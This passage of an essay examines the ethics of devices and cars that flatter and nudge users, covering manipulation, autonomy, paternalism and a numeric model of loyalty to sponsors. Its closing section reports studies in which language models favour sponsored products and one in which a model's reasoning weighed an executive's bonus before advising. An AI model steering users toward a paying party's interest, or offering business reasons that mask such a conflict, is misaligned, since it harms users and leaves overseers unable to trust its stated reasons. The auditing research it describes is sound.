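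On Klenk's account, even an accurate, relevant warning about fatigue counts as manipulative if the software chose it because it worked best. The driver has no reason to complain about that particular warning. It seems better to read Klenk's verdict as a criticism of the selection process, which will drop the warning as soon as something else works better.

A company could instead reward messages that leave drivers well informed and satisfied. It could ask a sample of drivers the next day why the car had made its suggestion and whether they were glad they had followed it. People who enjoyed a compliment may give kinder answers, but these rewards would still somewhat favour explanations over compliments.

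### In defence of friendly nudges

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges give reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to reasons of that kind. A default, for example, can work as a recommendation. If a car suggests leaving at 7 AM, a driver who knows little about fatigue may sensibly take this as advice from somebody who knows more. Critics and defenders of nudges have often assumed instead that nudges bypass reasoning, and disagreed only about whether this is acceptable. On Levy's view, refusing to nudge people can threaten their autonomy, because it withholds good reasons from them.

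Levy's argument can also apply to praise. Other people's approval is often evidence that someone is doing well, so it is reasonable to respond to it without working through the evidence each time. This is a strong defence of deserved praise, but it counts against flattery, which exploits the same response when the evidence is missing.

A user can respond reasonably to a nudge and still serve someone else's ends. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while being nudged, because many mental shortcuts are good rules and people can drop them when they see a better way. He adds that designers can rely on this ability to lead people towards the designers' own ends. For example, an insurer that decides what advice a car gives can steer a driver who sensibly trusts that advice, without confusing the driver.

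Another defence is that no presentation is neutral. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and each order affects patients differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another, and he uses the crowding as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for deliberately bumping his rival off the train.

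A device's spoken messages must have some tone and order, so a manufacturer can fairly say it has to choose those, but the messages never have to include a compliment.

The most appealing defence of flattery by devices is that people encourage each other in similar ways all the time. Teachers tell nervous pupils that they will do fine, and friends exaggerate each other's charms before a first date. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are common in human relationships and often harmless or even valuable, especially in courtship. Fellow philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people use it to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward moments. A device that never encouraged its users would be a poor teacher and probably a poor exercise coach.

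Noggle takes the opposite view of friendship, arguing that friends implicitly agree not to manipulate each other. The disagreement is partly about words, since he wouldn't call sincere encouragement manipulation. More useful here is Patricia Greenspan's suggestion, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a particular relationship. When a friend says "you'll be brilliant" before an interview, both people understand it as encouragement rather than a forecast. People buy a sleep tracker to find out how they slept, so equally generous feedback from the tracker violates the terms on which they use it.

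A teacher's encouragement also has safeguards that a device's may lack. Teachers can see when a pupil has stopped believing them, they normally have no sponsor, and they usually criticise as well as praise. An app could copy some of this by reporting bad weeks as plainly as good ones, whatever tone the user has picked.

### Transparency and consent

One condition for accepting a friendly nudge could be that a watchful person is able to spot each instance of it, as the philosopher Luc Bovens proposed in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009). He thought it was not enough to be open about the type of nudge, as a carmaker is when it writes "we use encouraging messages" in its privacy policy. But he also worried that announcing every instance would stop nudges from working.

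A watchful shopper can see that a shop has put the fruit at eye level. A driver would find it much harder to notice that software wrote a compliment for them alone and timed it for the moment when they usually give in, because they can't see what other drivers hear or what the car would have said to them at another time. To meet Bovens's condition, a car would need something like a button that showed who set the goal, which data the message relied on, and whether the compliment depended on the driver's record.

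T. M. Wilkinson argues in *Nudging and Manipulation* (2013) that influence a person has agreed to need not violate their autonomy. Sunstein likewise thinks that anyone who objects to manipulation as disrespectful must ask whether the person consented, or whether the influencer was right to assume that they would have. Version A has the best claim to consent, but even there the driver agreed to a goal and may not have agreed to every method of reaching it. Someone who asks for help to avoid driving tired has not asked for compliments, let alone false ones. A device could ask about the goal and the methods separately, using plain questions such as "Do you want encouragement, even when you've had a bad week?"

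### Nudges that survive disclosure

Bovens's worry about announcing nudges can be tested. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive. This is a document stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form came with an option already selected. Some participants learned about this default before they chose, and others learned afterwards and could revise their answers. The default still influenced their choices.

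In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) tested a default in a laboratory experiment where participants could contribute real money to climate protection. The default raised contributions, and telling participants about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not clearly weaken this effect. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019) found that explaining how a default works can even make it more effective.

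In more recent chatbot trials, "Sponsored" labels and a warning barely made Salvi and colleagues' chatbot less persuasive, whereas the barking dog in AI Watchdog reduced compliance considerably. The dog's warnings came just before each decision and, unlike a neutral label, signalled that something was wrong.

The more hopeful of two interpretations of influence that survives disclosure is that it never depended on secrecy. People may learn that somebody chose the default, think it a sensible recommendation and accept it, as Levy would expect. If so, an openly announced default is not hidden influence, and the argument against it fails at the second premise, at least on Susser and colleagues' account.

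The gloomy interpretation is that people knew about the influence but couldn't correct for it. If so, disclosure would protect companies from criticism without protecting users. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds manipulation without deception "more appalling than reassuring".

Choices alone can't show which interpretation is right, because people would accept the default under either one. Researchers would also have to ask whether people still endorsed their choice after time to think, and whether those who disliked the default managed to reject it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* lends the hopeful view some support by citing research in which nudges worked better on people who already wanted the option.

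These results may not carry over to compliments, because a compliment loses its value as evidence once the user learns that everyone gets it. A default can still be a good recommendation after its designer has explained it. Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed praise that they knew was unrelated to their work, but the experiment's reported results don't show whether they would have done what the computer asked.

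A direct test would give three groups of drivers the same suggestion. The first group would hear no compliment, the second would hear one, and the third would hear one after learning that the car praises everyone because praised drivers comply more often. If the second and third groups complied equally often, and more often than the first, disclosure would not have removed the effect of the flattery.

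Manufacturers can't assume that honesty about defaults would make their devices useless, so they have little excuse for hiding those defaults.

### Whether manipulation undermines autonomy

The third premise depends on what autonomy is. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguished between wanting something and wanting to be moved by that want. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to be moved by a different desire, so when they give in to the craving, they act on a desire they reject. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), similarly described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. Philosophers call these accounts hierarchical because people's attitudes to their own desires form a level above the desires themselves.

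On a hierarchical account, the message in version A can strengthen the driver's autonomy. The driver wants to go out tonight but wants to act on the desire to stay safe instead, and the car helps them do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more serious example, in which a friend manipulates a woman into not returning to an abusive partner she had decided to leave. Manipulation can therefore support a person's autonomous choice. Still, it seems that the friend should have used an honest method if one would have worked, so something may be wrong with manipulation even when it gives the person more control over their life.

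Buss objects more generally that manipulators don't undermine autonomy, because they usually need their targets to choose and so don't take the choice away. One reply is that people need accurate information to reach their own goals. A driver who wants cheaper insurance and doesn't know that the car reports to the insurer can still choose, but chooses badly by their own standards. Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence damages people's ability both to deliberate competently and to endorse the result as their own.

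If Buss is right, something else must explain why manipulation is sometimes wrong. One candidate is harm, since the manipulator may profit at the person's expense. Harm explains most of what is wrong with version C when the coffee is overpriced, but not what is wrong with tricking people for their own benefit. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. The General Motors case fits her view well, because selling drivers' data without permission would have been wrong even if nobody had changed how they drove. Massimo Renzo instead focuses on manipulation itself, arguing that manipulators turn a person's reasoning into a tool for the manipulators' ends, even when the end is that person's happiness.

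The argument against flattering nudges therefore doesn't work against all of them. It is strong when the user would have received the same praise whatever they did and would object if they learned who had arranged it, but weak when, for example, a runner has asked for encouragement and can see that the app also reports bad weeks. A single undeserved "well done" falls between these cases and is probably a small wrong, like those people commit and forgive every day.

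### Daily praise and a person's own standards

A device can repeat small compliments every day for years. Suppose a car scores each trip, and a driver who wants to arrive safely uses the score as a rough guide at first. The car praises high scores each evening. After a year, the driver judges every trip by its score, feels ashamed of an 85, and is glad to be someone who cares about scores.

On Frankfurt's account, nothing is wrong here, because the driver wants a high score and approves of wanting it. But the car may have shaped both the desire and the approval. This is a well-known problem for hierarchical accounts like Frankfurt's, because a person's attitudes towards their desires may be no more their own than the desires themselves.

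Dworkin answered by adding a condition he called procedural independence, which requires that the person's reflection itself be free of influences such as manipulation and deception. That seems right, but if manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, and people lack autonomy when someone has manipulated their reflection, then neither idea can fully explain the other. Some other consideration must explain why the car's influence was worse than that of a driving instructor, who also shapes a pupil's standards.

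A promising test is whether the driver would keep the standard after learning how they acquired it. Most people who learned that their instructor had taught them to value smooth braking would still value it, but a driver who learned that the carmaker had set the gold score to suit an insurer might well stop caring about it.

Little is known about whether daily praise changes standards in this way. Cheng and colleagues found that a single approving conversation made people surer that they had been right, but did not follow the participants for months. Drivers in Ebert and colleagues' study seem to have accepted a lenient grade for phone use, though the grade came from a score and not from compliments. People who used Beebo, the encouraging exercise chatbot, became kinder to themselves about missed goals, which could reflect either a healthier standard or a lower one.

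Daily praise could also have the opposite effect. People may stop noticing it, or it may give them enough confidence to manage without the device. To find out, researchers could give two groups the same scores for a year but praise only one group. At the start and end of the year, each person would rate the same set of imaginary nights or car journeys as good or bad. Repeating the ratings a few months after people stopped using the devices would show whether any change had lasted.

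## Paternalism and goals the user has chosen

A company whose device praises people every day can defend the praise as good for them, and sometimes it is. Steering people for their own good without asking them is still paternalism, which needs its own justification. Companies can avoid the charge by letting users choose the goal, though a goal the user picks may be only partly their own.

### What counts as paternalism

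According to Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people act paternalistically when they interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will benefit that person.

A car that refused to start for a tired driver could meet all three conditions. A car that advised the driver to stay at home probably wouldn't, because Dworkin doesn't think a warning label on a cigarette packet interferes with a smoker's liberty or autonomy. *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (Hausman, 2018) defines a policy as paternalist if it aims to benefit people by replacing their judgement with the policy-maker's in matters that are properly theirs to decide. This definition omits the first condition, so it suits household devices better, since most can steer people but can't stop them. Plain information still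 isn't paternalist under this definition, because it leaves the judgement to the user.

On the wider definition, none of the three versions of the late-trip message is paternalist. A fourth version would be, in which the carmaker sends the message unasked to protect tired drivers:

| Who is behind the message | Did the driver agree? | Aim | Paternalism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver, who asked for help (version A) | Yes | The driver's safety | No |
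| The insurer (version B) | No | Fewer claims | No |
| The café's owner (version C) | No | Sales | No |
| The carmaker, acting unasked | No | The driver's safety | Yes |

The insurer wants the driver to be safer only to reduce its own costs. For mixed motives, Hausman mentions a possible test, which is whether the policy would still exist if the person's own good were the only reason for it. If the insurer would stop sending the message once another company agreed to pay for all crashes after 11 PM, it is not acting paternalistically. A carmaker that also sells insurance may care about both safety and claims. It would count as paternalist on this test if its concern for drivers were enough by itself, though Dworkin's "only because" condition would exclude it.

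Not being paternalistic gives an insurer no moral advantage. It still has to show that the driver knew about the arrangement and got something fair in return, rather than that the driver benefits, as a paternalist would have to show.

Companies have good reason to sound paternalistic. "We want you home safe" is partly true, and a driver who believes it is less likely to ask what late trips cost the insurer. *Autonomy of the Nudged* notes that nudge designers are tempted to answer worries about autonomy by pointing to their good intentions. *One nudge forward, two steps back*, an article in the BMJ, says that supermarkets, which put sweets at children's eye level beside the checkout, direct shoppers towards "what they define as our interests (in other words, their own)".

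Paternalism can concern a person's means or their ends. In Dworkin's example, a seat-belt law corrects a poor choice of means by people who value safety more than convenience but don't bother to buckle up. But a helmet law overrides the ends of a motorcyclist who really prefers the wind in their hair to being safer. Many people who accept paternalism about means reject it about ends. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives satellite navigation as an example of paternalism about means, because the driver chooses the destination and the device only recommends a route.

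A sleep score can easily cross the line between helping users reach their goals and pushing them towards different ones. Suppose one person sleeps six hours because they wrongly think it is enough to feel rested, while another knows it isn't but prefers long evenings with friends. If a watch gives both of them 62 out of 100 and urges an earlier bedtime, the advice helps the first person get the rest they want but pushes the second to change their priorities.

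### Libertarian paternalism and its critics

Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argued in *Libertarian Paternalism* that companies and governments may steer people towards what is good for them as long as they leave every option open. For example, a cafeteria director has to put the food in some order, and can choose an order that is good for the customers, a random order, or one that makes them as obese as possible. Few people would recommend the last two. When a company enrolled employees in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%.

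In that paper, they wanted to measure whether people were better off "as objectively as possible". Their book *Nudge* changed the standard to "better off, as judged by themselves". A watchmaker could meet the first standard by asking doctors how much sleep people need, but meeting the second would require asking the wearers.

The newer standard doesn't specify when people should judge a nudge. Sunstein imagines Luke, who wants to take his heart medicine and approves of text reminders both before and after he gets them. Jonathan enjoys phoning friends while driving until vivid warnings make him stop, and then he can't imagine why anyone would do it. He might have refused the warnings beforehand, but he is now grateful for them. Mary is happy with whichever health plan her employer enrols her in. Sunstein accepts that the standard can't determine which nudge to use in a case like Mary's, although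 it still rules out nudges that people regret.

Praise makes users' later approval of a nudge even less informative, because a device that says "good decision" whenever someone follows its advice encourages them to think the advice was good. Hausman questions such approval more generally. If people are such poor judges of what is good for them that they need nudges, it is unclear why anyone should trust their judgement of the nudges.

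Hausman and Brynn Welch had earlier objected that nudges can reduce people's control over their own thinking. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their comparison between a seat-belt law and a subliminal television message telling viewers to brush their teeth, supposing that such messages worked. Although only the law removes an option, Hausman and Welch think the message could threaten liberty more, because it interferes with how people decide. Drivers know what the law requires and decide for themselves to obey it. By the same reasoning, a car that openly refuses to start after midnight might be less objectionable than one that times a compliment for when the driver is least able to resist it.

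Writing alone in 2018, Hausman was less worried, because nudges seemed too weak to do much damage. One of his examples is a trial in which reminders, payments and social support failed to get patients to take their medicine more reliably after a heart attack. The small effects in trials by US nudge units support his view, though a household device can repeat a nudge every night and keep adjusting the message.

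The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have the settled preferences that Thaler and Sunstein want to help them satisfy. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016), he finds two possible meanings in their phrase "as judged by themselves". The first is what people would choose with full information, perfect reasoning and complete self-control. This assumes that each person contains a rational agent whose preferences don't depend on how a cafeteria displays its food, and Sugden sees no good psychological evidence for one. The second is preferences that people acknowledge but fail to act on. Thaler's dinner guests, for example, thanked him for removing a bowl of cashews they couldn't stop eating. Sugden accepts that people want nudges of this kind, but thinks they are uncommon.

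To show why, he imagines a questionnaire for Jane, who knows the dietary advice but usually chooses cake. She might say that she can't resist it, that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that expert advice keeps changing, or that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. She admits to failing by her own standards only in the first answer.

Sunstein replied with an online survey of about 200 people, 70% of whom said they had some problem with self-control. This is weak evidence against Sugden. The question opened with the statement that many people believe they have such problems, which may have encouraged agreement. It also wasn't about any particular choice, and someone who admits to staying out too late in general may still have a good reason to go out tonight.

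Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, argue that even a well-meaning planner could not know enough to help. The planner would need to know people's true preferences, how biased they are, what they already do to control themselves, and how they would offset a push in one direction by changing something else. Biases also differ from person to person. In one study they cite, 29% of participants gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, but 37% gave too much weight to the future, so a push to save more would make things worse for many of them. A planner could also mistake self-control for a lack of it, since someone who eats dessert every weekend may be following a diet that allows it.

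In a talk the Cato Institute published as *Hayekian Behavioral Economics Oxymoron*, Sunstein answered that researchers can study what people choose when they are well informed and free of bias. Devices might also avoid treating everyone alike. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) argues that AI "choice engines" could help people overcome missing information and biases while respecting their autonomy. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) had warned that self-interested companies might use such tools to exploit the same biases. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine "is that it works". One reason to worry about success, according to Rizzo and Whitman, is that people may practise self-control less when something else does it for them. Hausman thinks there is some evidence for this, but not much.

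More data won't fully solve the knowledge problem either. A watch can record that its wearer was awake until 2 AM, but not whether they had lapsed or were at a sister's wedding. A language-model assistant could ask, which would be more respectful than guessing and probably more accurate.

### Stronger paternalism and dangerous driving

The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that governments should sometimes go further and stop people from making choices that defeat their own aims. She also thinks that nudges are no more respectful than rules. In a passage that Hausman quotes, she writes that nudgers don't treat people as capable of choosing well but "outmaneuver them by appealing to their irrationality". An open rule at least doesn't rely on a trick. It also works on people who ignore nudges, and tens of millions of people still smoke despite accurate warnings.

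The main drawback of coercion is that it also restricts people who had good reasons for their choice. Hausman mentions those for whom a cigar after dinner is worth a shorter life. This drawback is small for seat belts, which are cheap and barely inconvenient, but would be much larger for a device that enforced bedtimes.

A car that wouldn't start for a driver who had been awake for 20 hours would be a clear case of Conly's stronger paternalism if only the driver were at risk. On a public road, however, the driver could kill people who haven't agreed to the risk. The justification is then John Stuart Mill's harm principle rather than paternalism. *The citizen choice architect in an ultra-processed world* (Hertwig, 2023) describes this principle as the idea that states may exercise power over individuals to prevent harm to others. Lawmakers could require such a lock without knowing what the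 driver really wanted, so Sugden's objection would not apply. They would still have to show that the lock prevented crashes, and allow for somebody who had to drive to a hospital.

The harm principle supports stricter action against phone use at the wheel than against a poor diet. It doesn't justify a watch pushing earlier bedtimes on people who don't drive. It doesn't justify flattering drivers either, because a driver who endangers other people should be told so plainly.

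### Nudging oneself

People can avoid many of these objections by choosing their own nudges. In *Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) use the term self-nudging for using findings from behavioural science to arrange one's own surroundings. Reijula explains in The Decision Lab's *Giving People The Tools To Nudge Themselves* that many ordinary nudges can become self-nudges if people learn about the self-control problem and how the nudge deals with it, so that they can decide whether to use it. *Creating Citizen Choice Architects* (Hertwig and Reijula, Behavioral Scientist) recommends simple measures because people soon abandon complicated ones.

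A driver could self-nudge by making 7 AM the car's default departure time, or by hiding the gold score and keeping only the fatigue warning. Self-nudging therefore includes removing other people's nudges, but drivers can do this only if the manufacturer provides the settings.

Precommitment is stronger, because people decide in advance what will happen later or make it harder to change their minds. In the pension scheme Save More Tomorrow, employees agree to put part of each future pay rise into their savings. Because of loss aversion, people find it easier to give up money they haven't yet received. Thaler and Sunstein report that employees who joined at the first company to use the scheme raised their savings from 3.5% to 11.6% of pay in a little over two years. Very few dropped out, although they could leave at any time. They had volunteered, so other employees might not have saved as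 much.

A driver could precommit on Monday by telling the car to impose a ten-minute wait before any trip after midnight that week. The driver consented, so Dworkin's second condition isn't met and the wait isn't paternalistic. But on Friday night the driver may want to withdraw that consent. The precommitment would be useless if the driver could cancel the wait immediately, but a ban on cancelling would make Monday's decision final. The car could instead let the driver end the arrangement from the following morning, and always allow emergency trips without the wait.

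### Goals that are only partly the user's own

An insurer's app may let the driver pick a goal from a list, such as braking more gently, speeding less or driving less at night. In Ebert and colleagues' trial, choosing a goal didn't clearly improve driving more than being assigned one, so better results can't be the only reason to offer a choice. A driver who picks gentler braking has agreed to work on it, and the app may fairly remind them. But the insurer wrote the list, and may have left out goals that would help the driver without reducing claims, such as using less fuel. The choice would be more the driver's own if they could add a goal or decline them all without losing the discount. The app should at least show who wrote the list.

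Users also abandon goals. Someone might set a target of 10,000 steps a day in January and by May walk half as far. If they have lost motivation, a reminder is the help they asked for. But they may have taken up swimming, or decided, like Jane, not to be obsessive about resolutions. The step count doesn't show which of these happened, so after a few weeks of missed targets the watch should ask whether the user still wants the goal. If the user drops it in a calm moment and the maker keeps pushing for the sake of the user's health, the maker is acting paternalistically.

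In a shared home, a device may nudge one person towards a goal that someone else chose. One partner might tell the kitchen assistant to praise the other for choosing salad and to remark on late-night snacks, without the other's consent. This is paternalism if the first partner is worried about the other's health, but not if the worry is the grocery bill, though both involve using the assistant to manage the other's behaviour.

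Heating is different because both partners pay for it and both feel the cold. Either may reasonably ask the other to turn it down, and can do so in person. If the request comes as a scolding message from the thermostat, it hides who is asking, and the other partner can't argue with it. A device could avoid this by making personal comments only to people who have turned them on for themselves. Parents have more authority over young children, for whom the usual presumption against paternalism is reversed, but a teenager has a stronger claim to be asked first.

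### Agreeing to be flattered

Some people may want flattery. Suppose a woman who hates running asks her watch to tell her she's amazing every time she goes out, however slow she is. The watch isn't acting paternalistically, since she asked for this. She also knows the praise doesn't depend on how well she runs, so it works rather like a recording of a cheering crowd.

The case resembles a placebo that the patient has knowingly ordered. When a doctor secretly prescribes one, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the patient may be better off but reasons from false information. The runner avoids this problem only while she remembers the arrangement. After six months of hearing that she is amazing, she may start to believe it, or sign up for a race she isn't fit enough to run. Her consent in January can still cover flattery in June under these conditions:

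- **She agreed to the flattery itself.** She has to have asked for flattery and not just for help, knowing that the praise won't depend on how she runs.
- **The figures stay accurate.** The watch may call a slow run amazing, but it must still record it as slow and give her a straight answer when she asks how she is doing.
- **The purpose stays the same.** If an insurer starts paying for the messages, or the watch uses the same voice to sell shoes, she has to decide again.
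- **She can stop at any time.** Stopping should take one sentence, with no penalty and no hurt reply from the watch.
- **The watch asks again from time to time.** It should ask in neutral words and not straight after a compliment, because someone enjoying the praise is not well placed to judge whether she needs it.

The last condition deals with the problem in Jonathan's case. If flattery can change what people want, their approval of it just after hearing some is poor evidence that they would have chosen it otherwise. A week without praise before each renewal would give users a better basis for deciding, though many would find this tiresome. For something as minor as a watch that cheers its wearer on, a reminder every few months may be enough.

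These conditions are too demanding for a single kind word, which needs no permission, but they matter when a device flatters someone every day for a purpose.

### Whether a device has any business praising people

Praise can be out of place even when the person deserves it and wants it. Telech (2024), in *Standing to Praise*, argues that people lack the standing to praise if they aren't committed to the value in question. Praise invites the other person to join in valuing something, and someone who doesn't value it is in no position to invite them. A man who regularly texts at the wheel, for example, would sound odd congratulating a friend on her careful driving.

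On Telech's view, a car has no standing to praise drivers because it isn't committed to anything. Its maker might have some if it made sacrifices for safety, but a carmaker that congratulated drivers on ignoring their phones while selling advertising on the dashboard screen would have very little. Philosophers disagree about whether praise requires standing at all, and a driver can learn from an accurate compliment whoever gives it. Drivers who accept Telech's argument have reason to find the car's congratulations hollow, but the argument doesn't affect whether its count of hard brakes is accurate.

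Praise can also reinforce expectations about who should do what. Cardiff University's *Oppressive Praise* suggests that this may matter more than whether the praise is deserved, and discusses how people should distribute it. Suppose an AI kitchen assistant congratulates a father whenever he cooks and never mentions the mother's cooking. Each compliment may be accurate, but together they imply that cooking is her job and that he is doing a favour when he does it. Software that learns from users' responses could develop this pattern without anyone intending it if he replied to compliments more often than she did.

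Another objection is that an appliance that hands out gold stars treats adults as children. Suber (1999) notes in *Paternalism* that the word "paternalism" comes from the Latin for father, and badges for good behaviour normally come from parents and teachers. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Hausman quotes, sees paternalism as a failure to respect a person's capacity to judge or act for themselves.

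Hausman isn't very troubled by the charge of disrespect. People put handrails on stairs because anyone can fall, and nobody takes this as an insult. Defaults and reminders similarly allow for weaknesses that nearly everyone has. *Paternalism at a Distance* also argues that paternalism doesn't necessarily imply disrespect, though disrespect may accompany it.

The reply works better for defaults than for praise, because praise implies that the person might well have failed. This doesn't insult someone who has just run ten kilometres for the first time, and adults pay coaches and music teachers partly for their approval. But it can insult an adult when a refrigerator says "Well done!" for closing its door. The objection is therefore strongest against unrequested praise for things that any adult can do.

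Hausman adds that a policy would be more disrespectful if it singled out a group of competent adults as especially likely to choose badly. Companion robots for older people come close to doing this. ElliQ reminds its owners to drink water. If it also congratulated them on each glass, some would enjoy the attention, but others, after sixty years of running a household, might reasonably feel that it was talking down to them.

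## Whose objectives the device serves

A companion robot's reminder to drink water is good for its owner and for a health plan that might otherwise pay for a hospital stay. The reminder would sound the same whichever of them the robot's maker cared about more. Loyalty means putting the user's interests ahead of those of the provider and third parties when they conflict, so it has no visible effect when those interests align.

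When a driver is tired, both the driver and the insurer gain if the driver stays at home, so the late-trip message serves the driver's goal in version A and the insurer's in version B. But suppose the driver has slept all afternoon and told the car so. In version A, the driver only wanted to avoid driving tired, so there is no longer a reason to send the message. In version B, the insurer still wants the car to stay in the garage, because its formula uses the time of the trip and not the driver's tiredness. If the car sends the message anyway, it is serving the insurer's goal.

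Users can't rely on their own impressions to spot such a device. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, describes a study in which people found flattering and balanced chatbot replies equally neutral.

### A weight on the goal-setter's benefit

Suppose an electric car needs charging on a long drive, and its assistant recommends one of three stops. The carmaker earns commission on some of them, which makes it the goal-setter. Let *U* be the user's benefit from a stop, *P* the goal-setter's benefit, and λ (lambda) the weight on the goal-setter's benefit, from 0 to 1. The device picks the stop with the highest score:

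score = (1 − λ)*U* + λ*P*

| Stop | *U* | *P* | Score if λ = 0.2 | Score if λ = 0.4 | Score if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheap charger beside the motorway | 10 | 2 | **8.4** | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| B: a partner's slightly dearer charger | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | **7.2** | 7.0 |
| C: charger at a sponsor's shopping centre, off the route | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 7.0 | **7.5** |

A scores 10 − 8λ, B scores 8 − 2λ and C scores 5 + 5λ. The car therefore recommends A when λ is below 1/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 3/7, and C when it is above 3/7.

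A car with a λ of 0.3 recommends A, just as a car that served only the driver would. But if the partner raised its commission so that B was worth 12 to the carmaker instead of 6, B would score 9.2 against 7.6 for A, and the car would start recommending B even though nothing had changed for the driver. A device can therefore give good advice for years because nobody has paid enough to change it.

If the points stand for pounds, the ratio λ/(1 − λ) is the largest loss the device will impose on the user for each pound the goal-setter gains. Moving the driver from A to B costs the driver £2 and earns the carmaker £4, a loss of 50p per pound gained, which is the limit when λ is 1/3. Someone who measured the carmaker's benefit on a different scale would get a different λ from the same behaviour.

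λ describes a pattern of choices, and nobody has to write it into the software. A model trained on sales figures could show that pattern without anyone having chosen it.

Suppose λ is high enough for the car to recommend C, and half of drivers accept while the rest take A. Each driver who accepts loses 5 points compared with A, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If the car adds "You've driven beautifully today" and 60% accept, the expected loss rises to 3.0, while the carmaker's expected benefit rises from 6.0 to 6.8.

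Drivers may enjoy the compliment, but it would have to be worth half a point to the average driver to make up for the extra loss. The carmaker could also have given the same compliment while recommending A, where it would do no harm because A is already the best advice available to the driver.

### How an auditor could estimate the weight

To estimate λ, the weight the device gives to the goal-setter's gain (with 1 − λ on the user's), an auditor would need choices in which the user and the goal-setter want different things. Suppose one option costs the user *u* pounds more than the alternative and earns the goal-setter *p* pounds more. The device recommends that option only if λ is greater than *u*/(*u* + *p*), so each recommendation gives a lower or upper bound on λ.

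For example, the auditor might keep the user's loss at £2 and raise the commission step by step. If the car still recommends the user's best option when the commission is £4, λ is below 1/3. If it switches when the commission reaches £8, λ is above 1/5. Testing commissions between £4 and £8 would narrow the range. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the auditor would repeat each test many times and look for the commission at which the device favours the goal-setter half the time.

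The difficult quantity is *u*. A car may recommend a more expensive charger because its maker gets paid, or because the software overestimates how much this driver dislikes queues. Honest mistakes should sometimes lose money for whoever set the car's goals, whereas disloyal advice tends to favour whoever pays.

An auditor with access to the payment settings could avoid the difficulty by switching the commission on for a random half of identical test trips. If the car recommends B on 30% of trips without a commission and 55% with one, the payment caused the difference, regardless of how good B was for the driver. Outsiders can't run this test without the company's help, so a regulator would probably have to demand that help.

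The auditor should also record the wording. A car might always put A at the top of the list but compliment drivers only when they ask about C. Its rankings would give a λ of zero, but its praise would still push people towards the sponsor. The questions a device asks can steer people too. A car that asks "Would you like somewhere with good coffee?" has already started to favour C over A. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested shopping agents for this kind of steering, but with simulated shoppers, so it is evidence of a possible weakness and doesn't measure how often people fall for it.

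One number may not describe a whole device. A car could give unbiased advice about driver tiredness but biased advice about which charger to use, so an auditor would have to test each kind of advice separately.

### What models do when somebody else benefits

Researchers have started to test language models in conflicts of this kind, though not inside household devices. Kran and colleagues' 2025 tests for brand bias covered only the developers' own products, but later work added sponsors. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports that Wu and colleagues classified and tested conflicts between users' and advertisers' interests, that Wadi and Ma varied whom a shopping agent worked for, and that Allouah and colleagues found shopping agents respond differently to "sponsored" labels than to endorsements from the shop. An agent's advice can therefore depend on how a paid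 product is presented to it.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) used twelve models to repeat four experiments from an earlier study of such conflicts. For the older model GPT-3.5, its result was within four percentage points of the original study's central figure. It then added a user instruction of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), which removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. For those products, neither educating users nor comparing products solved the problem.

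This is encouraging because it suggests that the models could compare products fairly and did so when users asked. But few people will ask for a comparison table while driving, and a speaker can't read one out in a useful form. A manufacturer could make the instruction a permanent setting if it were willing to give up the sponsor's money. The replication also found three errors that could enter the experiments unnoticed because the original paper's description didn't rule them out, so an auditor whose results could cost a company millions would need to publish the code.

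In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), the outside interest was a boss's. In one trial, a chief executive's bonus depended on reaching an operating income of $9.8 million. The forecast was $30,000 short, and ending a research programme would save $75,000. The model's private reasoning mentioned the bonus and the need for an objective assessment, followed by arguments that money already spent on the programme was irrelevant and that proven products would bring better near-term returns.

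Models in these tests could mention the bonus openly and offer it as a business reason, instead of treating it as an interest to set aside. The experiment can't show whether a model recognised the conflict and suppressed it. That hardly matters to an auditor, but it means the reasons a device gives are poor evidence of its loyalty. A car could call the sponsor's charger convenient without hiding anything it "knew". Checking whether the advice changes when the payment changes gives better evidence.

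### Duties of loyalty

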